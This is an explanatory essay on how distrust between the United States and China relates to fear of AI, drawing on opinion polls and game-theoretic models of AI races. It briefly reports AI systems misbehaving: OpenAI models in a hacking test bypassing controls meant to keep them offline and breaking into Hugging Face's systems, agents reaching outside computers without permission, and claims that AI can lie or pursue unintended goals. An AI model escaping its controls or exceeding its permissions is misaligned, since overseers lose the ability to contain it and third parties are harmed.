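# Distrust between states, fear of artificial intelligence, and the case for multilateral cooperation on AI risk

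## What does it mean to say that distrust between states drives fear of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which used to need human thought, such as writing software, analysing images or planning a journey. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers need a great deal of compute to train and run these systems. Compute is processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. American companies lead at the frontier and Chinese companies follow, with access to about one-seventh as much compute as America has, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

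Developers and governments see several dangers in AI, including new weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or operators' intentions in ways they cannot easily stop. An opinion article in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, recounted a case from July 2026 disclosed by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

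Many writers trace much of the danger of AI to relations between states. They argue that each country hurries because it expects the other to hurry, and that the result is an AI race, a competition in which being first matters enough that rivals trade caution for speed. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) makes the argument in its headline and reports analysts' warnings that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, list half a dozen others who want the United States and China to work together on AI risk, including the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, the former American diplomat in Beijing David Meale, and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. Xiao (2025), in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, reports that in March 2025 Friedman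 compared such work with the nuclear arms control of the 1970s. Friedman also worries about the effect of AI on relations between the two countries, because he expects AI systems without common standards of trust to leave them unable to do anything together.

In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a speech he gave in Beijing on 24 March 2025, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said he asks the people leading AI development two questions. The first is why they move so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them answer that they would rather go carefully, but that if they slowed down and their competitors did not, the most ruthless people would come to dominate the world. He then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) they are building, and the same people tell him they could.

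Harari calls this a paradox because humans have thousands of years of experience with one another and almost none with AI. People once trusted nobody outside a band of a few dozen, and some now live in nations of more than a billion. He says even primitive AI systems can already lie and adopt goals their developers did not foresee. He concludes that "we should build more trust between humans" before anyone develops superintelligent AI. Six months later, he told an audience in Shanghai to measure progress by the strength of cooperation rather than the speed of technology, according to the Shanghai government's *AI requires compassion, not just speed, historian warns* (2025).

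The developers' two answers do not strictly contradict each other. A developer can test and alter its own model but not a competitor, so it may reasonably trust the model more, even if the model does not deserve much trust. Harari also does not name the people he asked, and "competitors" in his account includes companies as well as countries. An American developer who cannot trust a competitor may well be thinking of another American company, and better relations between the United States and China would do little to reduce that distrust.

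Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, made a more practical appeal in October 2026 at the Bund Summit, an annual conference in Shanghai. According to the Global Times article, he called on China and the United States to put aside their mutual distrust to address the risks of AI, and to learn from Cold War arms control. The article's author, who directs an institute of cyberspace governance at Fudan University, was paraphrasing him. Eastmoney's *美国前财政部长鲁宾：中美应高度重视AI安全并加强合作* (2026), a Xinhua Finance report of the speech, does not mention distrust. In it, Rubin says that open-source technology makes AI easier to use, that AI's ability to improve itself is advancing faster, that cyberattacks and other serious harms are fairly likely, and that the world has no adequate plan for them. He wants the two countries to cooperate but admits that no mechanism exists yet. Judging by these reports,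 Rubin fears the technology, and distrust matters because it hinders a remedy.

### Three claims under one phrase

Harari's developers and Rubin are making different points, and the phrase "distrust drives fear of AI" blurs them. It can mean any of the following:

- (a) People fear AI because they fear other countries.
- (b) Governments fear a rival's AI more than they fear AI itself.
- (c) Distrust makes the development of AI more dangerous than it would otherwise be.

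Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the citizens of a small country know AI mainly from news of a hostile neighbour's drones, and would see it as a useful office tool if the neighbour became friendly. Claim (a) holds for them. But their government has listened to its own engineers and worries more about systems that nobody can switch off. And because neither country builds frontier AI (the neighbour buys its systems abroad), their quarrel doesn't make any developer work faster.

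Claim (b) alone could hold in a country that is far ahead of its rival in AI. Its government ranks the rival's AI above every other danger, while its citizens worry about their jobs and their children. The government fears theft and sabotage so much that it locks down the laboratories and forbids the use of any model that has not passed months of checks. In this case, distrust makes development slower and probably safer.

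Only claim (c) is true in a case where the public and governments of two countries fear AI and think little about foreigners. Both governments would like to slow down, but neither believes the other would do the same, so each halves the time its developers spend on testing. Distrust between the governments then causes much of the danger from AI but none of the fear. Harari's developers come close to this case if the competitors they have in mind are foreign.

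Public figures' remarks are not always easy to match to one claim. In Seoul in October 2026, Kamala Harris, the former US vice-president, named three existential dangers: cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons and systems escaping human control. The Business Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that she also said rivalry with China should not rule out cooperation on shared risks. Except perhaps for the weapons, the dangers she named could exist even in a world with one government. President Donald Trump's remarks are much closer to claim (b). When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", as Hindustan Times reported. In November he said that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put his country "in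 a deep second position". Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) quotes this alongside a remark by China's president, Xi Jinping, that AI should be "always under human control". Xi's remark does not prove that Beijing fears losing control of AI more than losing the race, because a government that is behind has its own reasons to speak in favour of restraint.

Claim (c) also covers two kinds of harm. Distrust may speed developers up, which is the harm Harari describes. It may also keep governments from telling each other about accidents or sharing ways to prevent them, and Rubin's appeal is more relevant to this second harm. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, describes the second harm from Beijing, where she is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. She writes that the two countries agree on a number of risks, but each judges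 any joint project first by whether it would help the other side.

### Distrust is not the same as enmity

Distrust here means a state's belief that another state would probably exploit its restraint instead of returning it. It differs from enmity, which is how bad a state thinks it would be if its rival won. The reply that Harari heard expresses both distrust ("Our competitors will not slow down") and enmity ("the most ruthless will dominate the world"). Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is about how much is at stake, and he could believe it while also believing that Xi would keep any promise he made.

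Distrust and hostility do not always occur together. A participant at the 2026 Bund Summit wrote in Financial Express' *Sino-American stability?* that the Chinese attendees did not trust Trump's newly constructive tone towards their country, because abrupt changes of policy are normal for his administration. A state can have the same doubt about a friendly government. In the Cold War, by contrast, Washington and Moscow were enemies but still signed arms control treaties because, according to the Global Times article, they recognised a common interest in preventing human annihilation.

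The remedy depends on whether a state is driven by distrust or enmity. A state that holds back only out of distrust should become willing to slow down once it has good reason to be confident that its rival is slowing down too. That confidence need not rest on goodwill. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an AI safety pact could work between countries that do not trust each other at all. Enmity is harder to address. A state that thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe may refuse a deal even when it is fairly sure of the rival's good faith, because even a small chance of cheating is enough to deter it.

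### Why AI may sharpen the security dilemma

States can also frighten each other without meaning to. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm even though neither wants conflict. The political theorist John Herz named the idea in the mid-twentieth century, and Xiao applies it to AI, arguing that if China and the United States gave up all cooperation out of fear, neither would be safer. In 1978, the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and a state cannot tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Under those conditions, even a state that only wants to be left alone has reason to arm early.

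The Fudan scholar in Global Times describes such a cycle in AI. The United States restricts China's access to technology to protect its lead. China responds by building its own capacity, and Washington sees this as a new threat and adds restrictions. He blames the cycle on American "hegemonic anxiety". Officials in Washington would disagree about where it began, and it is unclear whether the two governments misread each other or have incompatible goals. But three features of the technology make such a cycle easier to start and harder to stop.

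Civilian and military users rely on the same models and chips. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous manoeuvre and routine back-office work among the military uses of AI. Much of this is close to what a logistics company or a bank might want. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that users from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered surveillance data and weapons plans into Claude, its commercial model. If that is right, an army can put AI to military use without a secret laboratory, and a foreign observer cannot tell from looking at a new data centre whom it will serve. This almost exactly matches Jervis's second condition. His first is harder to judge, because the skill of finding software flaws is equally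 useful to attackers and to the engineers who want to fix them.

Capabilities are also hard to observe. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images and roughly estimate a country's compute, as the one-seventh figure for China shows. Neither method reveals what a particular model can do, or what its owners intend to do with it. Xiao argues that because AI systems are complex, opaque and quick to change, intentions are hard to verify and risks are hard to assess, so governments come to fear miscalculation as well as accidents. A cautious government that lacks this information will tend to assume the worst. War on the Rocks quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had this problem in mind when he told reporters that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency".

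AI models can also be copied. A finished model is a set of files, so a thief who obtains the files has the model. Competitors can also use distillation, in which they train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Hindustan Times reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors in this way, probably with their government's knowledge, and that China's commerce ministry replied that the practice was standard in the industry. A leader that expects others to copy its work has reason to work faster and hide more, and this secrecy makes its capabilities even harder for others to observe. But if a follower can catch up within months by copying, coming first is worth less, and there is less reason to take risks to get there.

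The risk of losing control of AI may soften the dilemma further, because a state gains nothing from a rival's accident that spreads across borders. Each state therefore has a reason to want its rival's engineers to do well, and missiles never gave the superpowers quite the same reason. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that an American group travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss the risk of losing control and found common ground.

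### What would count as evidence

Surveys can test claim (a) if they ask what people fear from AI as well as how much they fear it. If the claim is right, fear of AI should rise and fall with hostility towards other countries, and in an experiment that mentions a foreign rival to only half of the respondents, that half should report more fear. Comparisons between countries are a less precise test. According to the World Economic Forum, 72% of Chinese consumers but only 32% of American ones expressed trust in AI in 2024. Both countries are part of the rivalry, so rivalry alone cannot explain that gap.

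The useful evidence for claim (b) comes from choices where the two fears favor different options, such as whether to run a safety test that would shorten a country's lead by months, or whether to share safety methods that would also help the rival. Speeches are weaker evidence because leaders address them partly to voters and partly to each other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump argued regulation could let China overtake the United States, and that Beijing responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Either statement would be convenient for a government whether it feared AI a great deal or hardly at all. Knowing what each government would do if it were certain of the other's restraint would be better evidence, because distrust could not then explain a refusal to slow down.

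Claim (c) is the hardest to test, because it compares the actual world with one in which states trust each other. Formal models of races can show when distrust should lead to haste. Records from companies and ministries can show whether anyone cut a test short or delayed a rule, and whether they did so because of a foreign rival or a domestic one. A list of accidents cannot replace this evidence, because known incidents reflect what each country's models can do and what its companies are willing to admit, as well as how much they are rushing. Khaleej Times notes that most of the worry about AI has come from incidents at American laboratories. This does not establish that the leading country takes the greater risks, because Chinese models are less capable, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might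 hurt their reputation.

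## How much of the fear of AI is really fear of other countries?

Claim (a), that people fear AI because they fear other countries, is the easiest of the three to check against polls. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026 and found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while only 9% were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

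The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so many people probably began to worry when they saw what the technology could do. The timing alone can't confirm this, because the United States also imposed sweeping limits on chip exports to China in October 2022. But the concerned share has stayed at about half since 2023, even though the rivalry between the two countries has continued.

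### What people say they are afraid of

Open questions reveal more about people's fears than a list of dangers does, because the list partly determines the answers. In June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults and asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to explain why in their own words (*Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 2025). Of this group, 27% wrote that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% wrote about false information, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other misuse.

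None of these four themes is about a foreign country. Some of the people who wrote about misuse may have had hostile governments in mind, but the man Pew quotes was thinking of criminals who fake someone's likeness. The 17% who wrote about control did not all mean an AI system that escapes its operators, since the man Pew quotes on that theme complained that society would regulate AI too slowly. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, found similar reasons for thinking AI unsafe: inaccurate information, malicious use by bad actors, and too little control and regulation.

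Jobs are not among Pew's four themes, although most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park found that 71% expect fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In 2026, Gallup found that 79% expect fewer over the next ten years, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share at seven in ten. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of June 2026, reported in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% worried that AI could cost someone in their household a job and 37% did not. Many people seem to expect job losses without giving them as their main reason for calling AI dangerous.

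An earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll asked the same 4,446 American adults about several fears in August 2025 (Davis, 2025, *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*). It found that 77% worried that someone could use AI to stir up political chaos (Lange and Alper, Reuters), and 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently (The Daily Star). On war, Ipsos asked a different kind of question, whether the military should ever let AI choose targets, and 48% said never, 24% were open to it and 28% were unsure.

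Weapons rank higher when pollsters list them as an option. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv asked 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China in mid-2024 to rank seven risks. Autonomous weapons and job losses were the most common top concerns. But the survey described the weapons risk as civilian casualties without saying whose weapons would cause them, and none of the seven risks was about a rival country.

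An older survey allows a fairer comparison. In 2019, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey of 2,000 Americans for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They asked how likely each of 13 problems was to affect large numbers of people in the United States, and how important each was. GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that respondents put the likelihood of a US-China arms race in AI at 60% on average, compared with 69% for both surveillance and digital manipulation. Multiplying likelihood by importance puts the arms race level with biased hiring and mistaken diagnoses, in the lower middle of the list. The same respondents judged 15 global risks, and thought conflict between major countries (60%) more likely than harm from AI (45%). At that time, Americans feared other countries more than AI, so fear of foreigners was not enough to make AI frightening.

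The strongest poll evidence for claim (a) comes from a survey that asked directly about foreign attack, which Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American competitiveness in technology. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten Americans think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States within twenty years, and 43% think it very likely. The first figure is higher than the share who expect job losses, although "somewhat likely" is a low bar. Fear of foreign AI is therefore very common when a pollster raises it, but people rarely bring it up themselves.

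The polls support only a rough ranking of AI fears in the United States. Job losses and false information are at or near the top. The erosion of human abilities comes first when people answer in their own words, and loss of control over AI ranks just behind false information. War and foreign rivals are harder to place because few pollsters ask about them in the same terms as the other fears.

### Are the people who worry about China the ones who worry about AI?

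RAND, an American research institute, asked 2,000 adults in the spring of 2025 how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% answered 6 or more and 38% answered 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). People who knew AI applications well were as worried about China as people who did not. RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader views of competition with China rather than from fear of AI itself. This is plausible, but familiarity is a weak measure of fear, since someone who knows ChatGPT well may either love or dread it.

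Pew's June 2026 survey offers another check because the same people answered questions about their concern over AI and about the race to develop it. In *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026), 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. If rivalry drove the fear, the age groups that place the most importance on leading should also be the most concerned about AI.

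| Age | More concerned than excited about AI | Think US leadership in AI extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 26% |
| 30–49 | 51% | 37% |
| 50–64 | 47% | 51% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 56% |

Among Americans under 65, the age groups that care less about leading in AI are more concerned about it. Those under 30 care least about leading, but their concern has risen from 31% in 2021 to 55%. The oldest group is high on both measures, so rivalry may account for some of its fear. Averages for age groups cannot show what individuals think, and a person may want the country to lead for the sake of prosperity. Still, it would be strange if fear of China mainly affected the people who care least about beating China.

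Attitudes also differ by political affiliation. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important to lead. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a study of which arguments about AI persuade Americans, found that conservatives worried more than liberals that foreign powers, above all China, could obtain advanced chips and use them against the United States. So for some Americans, fear of AI includes fear of China.

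### Do countries in the same rivalry share the same fear?

According to the World Economic Forum's figures, Chinese consumers trusted AI more than twice as much as American consumers did. If people feared AI mainly because of the rival country, the Chinese should be at least as afraid as Americans, because China is behind in AI.

Few Americans think their country is ahead in AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 36% said China was more advanced, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were equal, and 33% were not sure. Believing that China is ahead could make Americans more afraid of AI, but it cannot explain all of their concern. In the same survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 16% of the sample were more concerned but did not say that China was ahead.

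There is little evidence from inside China. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, as the least likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But 60.7% believed that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. These students seem to accept something like claim (c), that bad relations make AI more dangerous, without finding AI especially frightening. Elite students are not typical of China, and people there may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

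Pew's survey of 25 countries in 2025 covers far more of the world, though not China. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults between January and April, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), which reported that Americans were the most anxious of all. Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, as Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, report. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives the medians for the other three:

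| Regulator | Trust it | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

By these medians, more people distrust than trust the United States to regulate AI, and a clear majority distrust China. Yet fear of AI is greatest in the United States, which leads the field. If that fear were mostly of foreign countries, it should be greatest outside the United States and China, in places that can do little about what either government decides.

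Distrust at home may better explain the American case. Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site dev.ua, found that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed and far below the average of 54%. This must come from a different survey than Pew's, because Poushter and colleagues found the lowest trust in Greece. The low US figure fits the complaint of the man who told Pew that society would be too slow to control AI. But no one has shown that distrust of Washington causes the fear, and people who already fear AI may doubt that any government can handle it.

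Geography seems to affect opinions of military AI. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. They described six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, with different degrees of human control. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial in general, followed by a hawkish outlook on the use of force. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive.

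Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see these systems as strategically necessary. If so, fear of foreign countries can make people want more AI, at least for their own armed forces. Under claim (a), fear of foreigners is a reason to fear AI, which leaves out this possibility.

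### Does mentioning China change people's minds?

Comparisons between groups cannot establish causation. An experiment could, but nobody seems to have tested on a large scale whether mentioning a foreign rival makes people more afraid of AI. Existing studies measure support for policies rather than fear, and most are polls with no control group.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey included the best-known experiment. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it, all respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

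- A senior security official argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning, but appealed to the use of AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages.

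On average, people weakly agreed with both more military investment and more cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only -0.05, so people who wanted more investment were about as likely as others to want cooperation. Most of the articles made little difference, but Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Hawking's warning described the same danger and did not have this effect, so the result may depend on the wording or the speaker. The official's call to stay ahead of China had no clear effect either.

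This study was randomised, but it provides little evidence about claim (a). Even the control group had read about an arms race with China, so everyone answered with the rival in mind. Zhang and Dafoe also measured what people wanted the government to do, not how afraid they were, and they ran the study years before most Americans had used a chatbot.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a larger shift. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that let the country develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for speed rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the threat itself and how much from hearing the same question twice with a strong hint in between.

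Newer polls make the trade-off explicit. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of Americans would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. That question did not mention China, but Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A year earlier, however, most voters in another poll by the same firm had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. Voters want both safety and an American lead, and most choose safety when they cannot have both. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by an artists' campaign, which has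 its own interest in regulation. It found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology.

Worry about China seems to affect whom people want in charge of AI more than whether they want anyone in charge. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used the same RAND survey to study whom Americans would trust most to manage very capable AI systems. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Of those who did choose an option, more than half preferred either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

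Sargent and colleagues then estimated how each attitude changed the odds of choosing an option over "none of the above", holding age, sex, income and the other attitudes constant. Each extra point of concern about Chinese dominance on the ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%. It had no detectable effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership or saying that no oversight was necessary. People who fear China lean towards American control, but that fear does not seem to make them reject oversight.

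People's opinions of AI weapons also depend on what other countries do. Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depended on other nations developing them first. In Engagious' tests, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. This is distrust in the strict sense, and it affects which remedy they will accept, but it does not show that they fear AI because of China.

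### Which dangers would remain if all states trusted each other?

Polls record what people fear, but people may not know when distrust between states lies behind a fear. One way to identify such fears is to imagine a world in which all states rightly trust one another and ask which dangers would remain. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe divide the dangers into three kinds. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way its developers or operators did not intend. In misuse, someone deliberately does harm with a system that works as designed. Structural risk comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI, and can lead to harm even when nobody is malicious and nothing malfunctions. For example, two armies might both hand decisions to machines because each fears the other will react faster.

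Accidents would certainly remain even if states trusted each other. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own test, which went wrong without any action by a foreign government. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would not have fixed the controls that the models bypassed. The same is true whenever a company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) reach outside computers without permission because the company has set up a test badly or misjudged what the agents can do. A friendlier world might have fewer such accidents if companies hurried less, and governments might warn each other sooner, but engineers would still have to solve the same technical problem.

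Much misuse of AI would also remain. Criminals would still fake voices and steal identities, and politicians could still mislead their own voters. Lange and Alper's example of political fakery was domestic. President Trump had posted an AI-generated video of Barack Obama being arrested. Attacks by foreign governments, which nearly nine in ten Americans think at least somewhat likely, would mostly disappear, along with foreign propaganda and the theft of secrets. Terrorists and rebel groups could still use AI weapons, though governments that trusted each other would find it easier to act against them together.

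Trust between states would make the most difference to structural risk. It would remove the military reasons to hurry and to let machines make decisions that humans would make too slowly. Companies would still replace workers and release products quickly to beat each other, and students would still let chatbots do their thinking. Job losses and the erosion of human abilities, two of the fears Americans express most often, depend little on whether their government trusts China's.

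Claim (a) is right that part of the fear of AI is fear of what a hostile government would do with it. Many people share this fear, and it is probably strongest among older and more conservative Americans, and perhaps among Europeans who distrust Russia. But the claim is a poor explanation of the fear of AI in general. Most of the worries people describe in their own words have little to do with foreign countries, and the young Americans who care least about the AI race have become more worried than most older Americans.

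None of this counts against claim (c). Someone can fear that people will lose control of AI without thinking about China, even if rivalry with China led a laboratory to shorten its tests. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly criticize discussions of accidents and misuse, which tend to stop at the last step before the harm, with the faulty system or the person who abused it. Poll respondents who answer in a sentence or two will usually stop there too.

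## When does distrust make racing the sensible choice?

According to claim (c), distrust makes AI more dangerous, partly because a state that expects its rival to race will race as well. Whether that is a sensible reaction depends on what the state stands to gain and lose, and a simple game makes this precise. Two states each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race towards very powerful AI or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, label the four possible outcomes, which look like this to one of the states:

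- N: neither state races.
- UR: it races alone.
- R: both race.
- UN: only the rival races.

The letters also stand for how much the state values each outcome. Let p be the probability, in this state's opinion, that the rival will hold back. If the state holds back too, it gets N with probability p and UN with probability 1 − p. If it races, it gets UR with probability p and R with probability 1 − p. Holding back is at least as good as racing if

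p × N + (1 − p) × UN ≥ p × UR + (1 − p) × R.

Collecting the terms with p on one side and the terms with 1 − p on the other gives

p × (N − UR) ≥ (1 − p) × (R − UN).

Here N − UR is what the state would lose by racing against a rival that holds back, and R − UN is what it would save by racing against a rival that races. If both are positive, solving for p gives

p ≥ (R − UN) / [(N − UR) + (R − UN)].

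The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which a state's own restraint pays. Some numbers show how it moves:

| Case | N | UR | R | UN | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Cheating gains less | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Being cheated costs less | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Winning alone is best | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | None |

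In the starting case, the state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the rival will too. In the last case, racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice.

Distrust and enmity affect different parts of the formula. Distrust is a low p, while enmity mainly lowers UN, because it makes a rival's victory look worse. If UN falls from 0 to −9 and the other values stay at the starting point, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%, and a state that is 80% sure of its rival's restraint will still race. Conversely, a state with a threshold of 1/3 should hold back even if it distrusts its rival and sees only a 40% chance that the rival will do the same.

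### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

The first three cases are stag hunts. In a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, but wants to hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The last case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint.

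Distrust causes the race only in a stag hunt, where both states will stop if they have good reason to expect restraint from each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to win causes the race. Reassurance alone cannot stop it, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back knows it can win unopposed. Stopping such a race requires changing the payoffs, for example through a penalty or a check that exposes cheating early.

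If two states play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with no known end, each may hold back for fear that the other will punish it later. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explain why this may not work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Whoever builds AGI ends the game, so there may be no later round in which to punish anyone. In their repeated version of the game, cooperation is easiest when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Governments that expect AGI within a year or two have less to fear from future punishment.

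### Which game are states in?

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the first state to build AGI gains more than the second, and a state that races against a careful rival is more likely to be first. If either state races, both face the same harm from the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from racing alone is greater than this harm, and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

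With their payoffs, the formula above gives a trust threshold equal to the gain from racing alone divided by the shared cost. Suppose being first is worth 10 points more than being second, and racing alone raises a state's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. The gain is then 3 points. If the shared cost is 6 points, the threshold is 1/2, and if the cost is 30 points, it is 1/10. If the cost is 2 points, the threshold is 3/2, so even complete trust would not stop the race.

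So a lot depends on how large the danger is compared with the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the danger is large enough to make the race a stag hunt. They start with the assumptions of people who want their country to race: AGI is feasible soon, it would let its owner dominate everyone else, national security depends on who gets it, and other states are racing or soon will be. They then change the payoffs in three steps. The formula gives the thresholds in the last column.

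| Step | N | UR | R | UN | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Racing brings catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The catastrophic risks include a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, and a war started by a state that fears it is about to lose the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect haste to make all of these more likely. But with the payoffs they assign, the shared risk of catastrophe is not enough to produce a stag hunt. They subtract it only from the payoff when both states race, although a state that races alone could also lose control of its AI. If they had also lowered the payoff from racing alone (UR), the risk would have contributed more to producing a stag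 hunt.

Instead they lower UR because winning may be worth less than its supporters think. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. They also raise N because states that cooperate can share safety research and agree on rules. Raising N is the most doubtful step, because two states that hold back independently would get few of those benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so the threshold of 1/3 is not an estimate of how much trust Washington or Beijing needs.

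Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same conclusion from nearly the opposite assumption about the prize. They accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They also assume that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. They then argue that a state which believes all this should be afraid to race:

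- A rival that expects to end up at the winner's mercy has reason to attack before the project is finished.
- A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control.
- The few people in charge of such a system could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

In Katzke and Futerman's numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being the only one to hold back 0, which puts the trust threshold at just 1/9. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, but this contradicts their text.)

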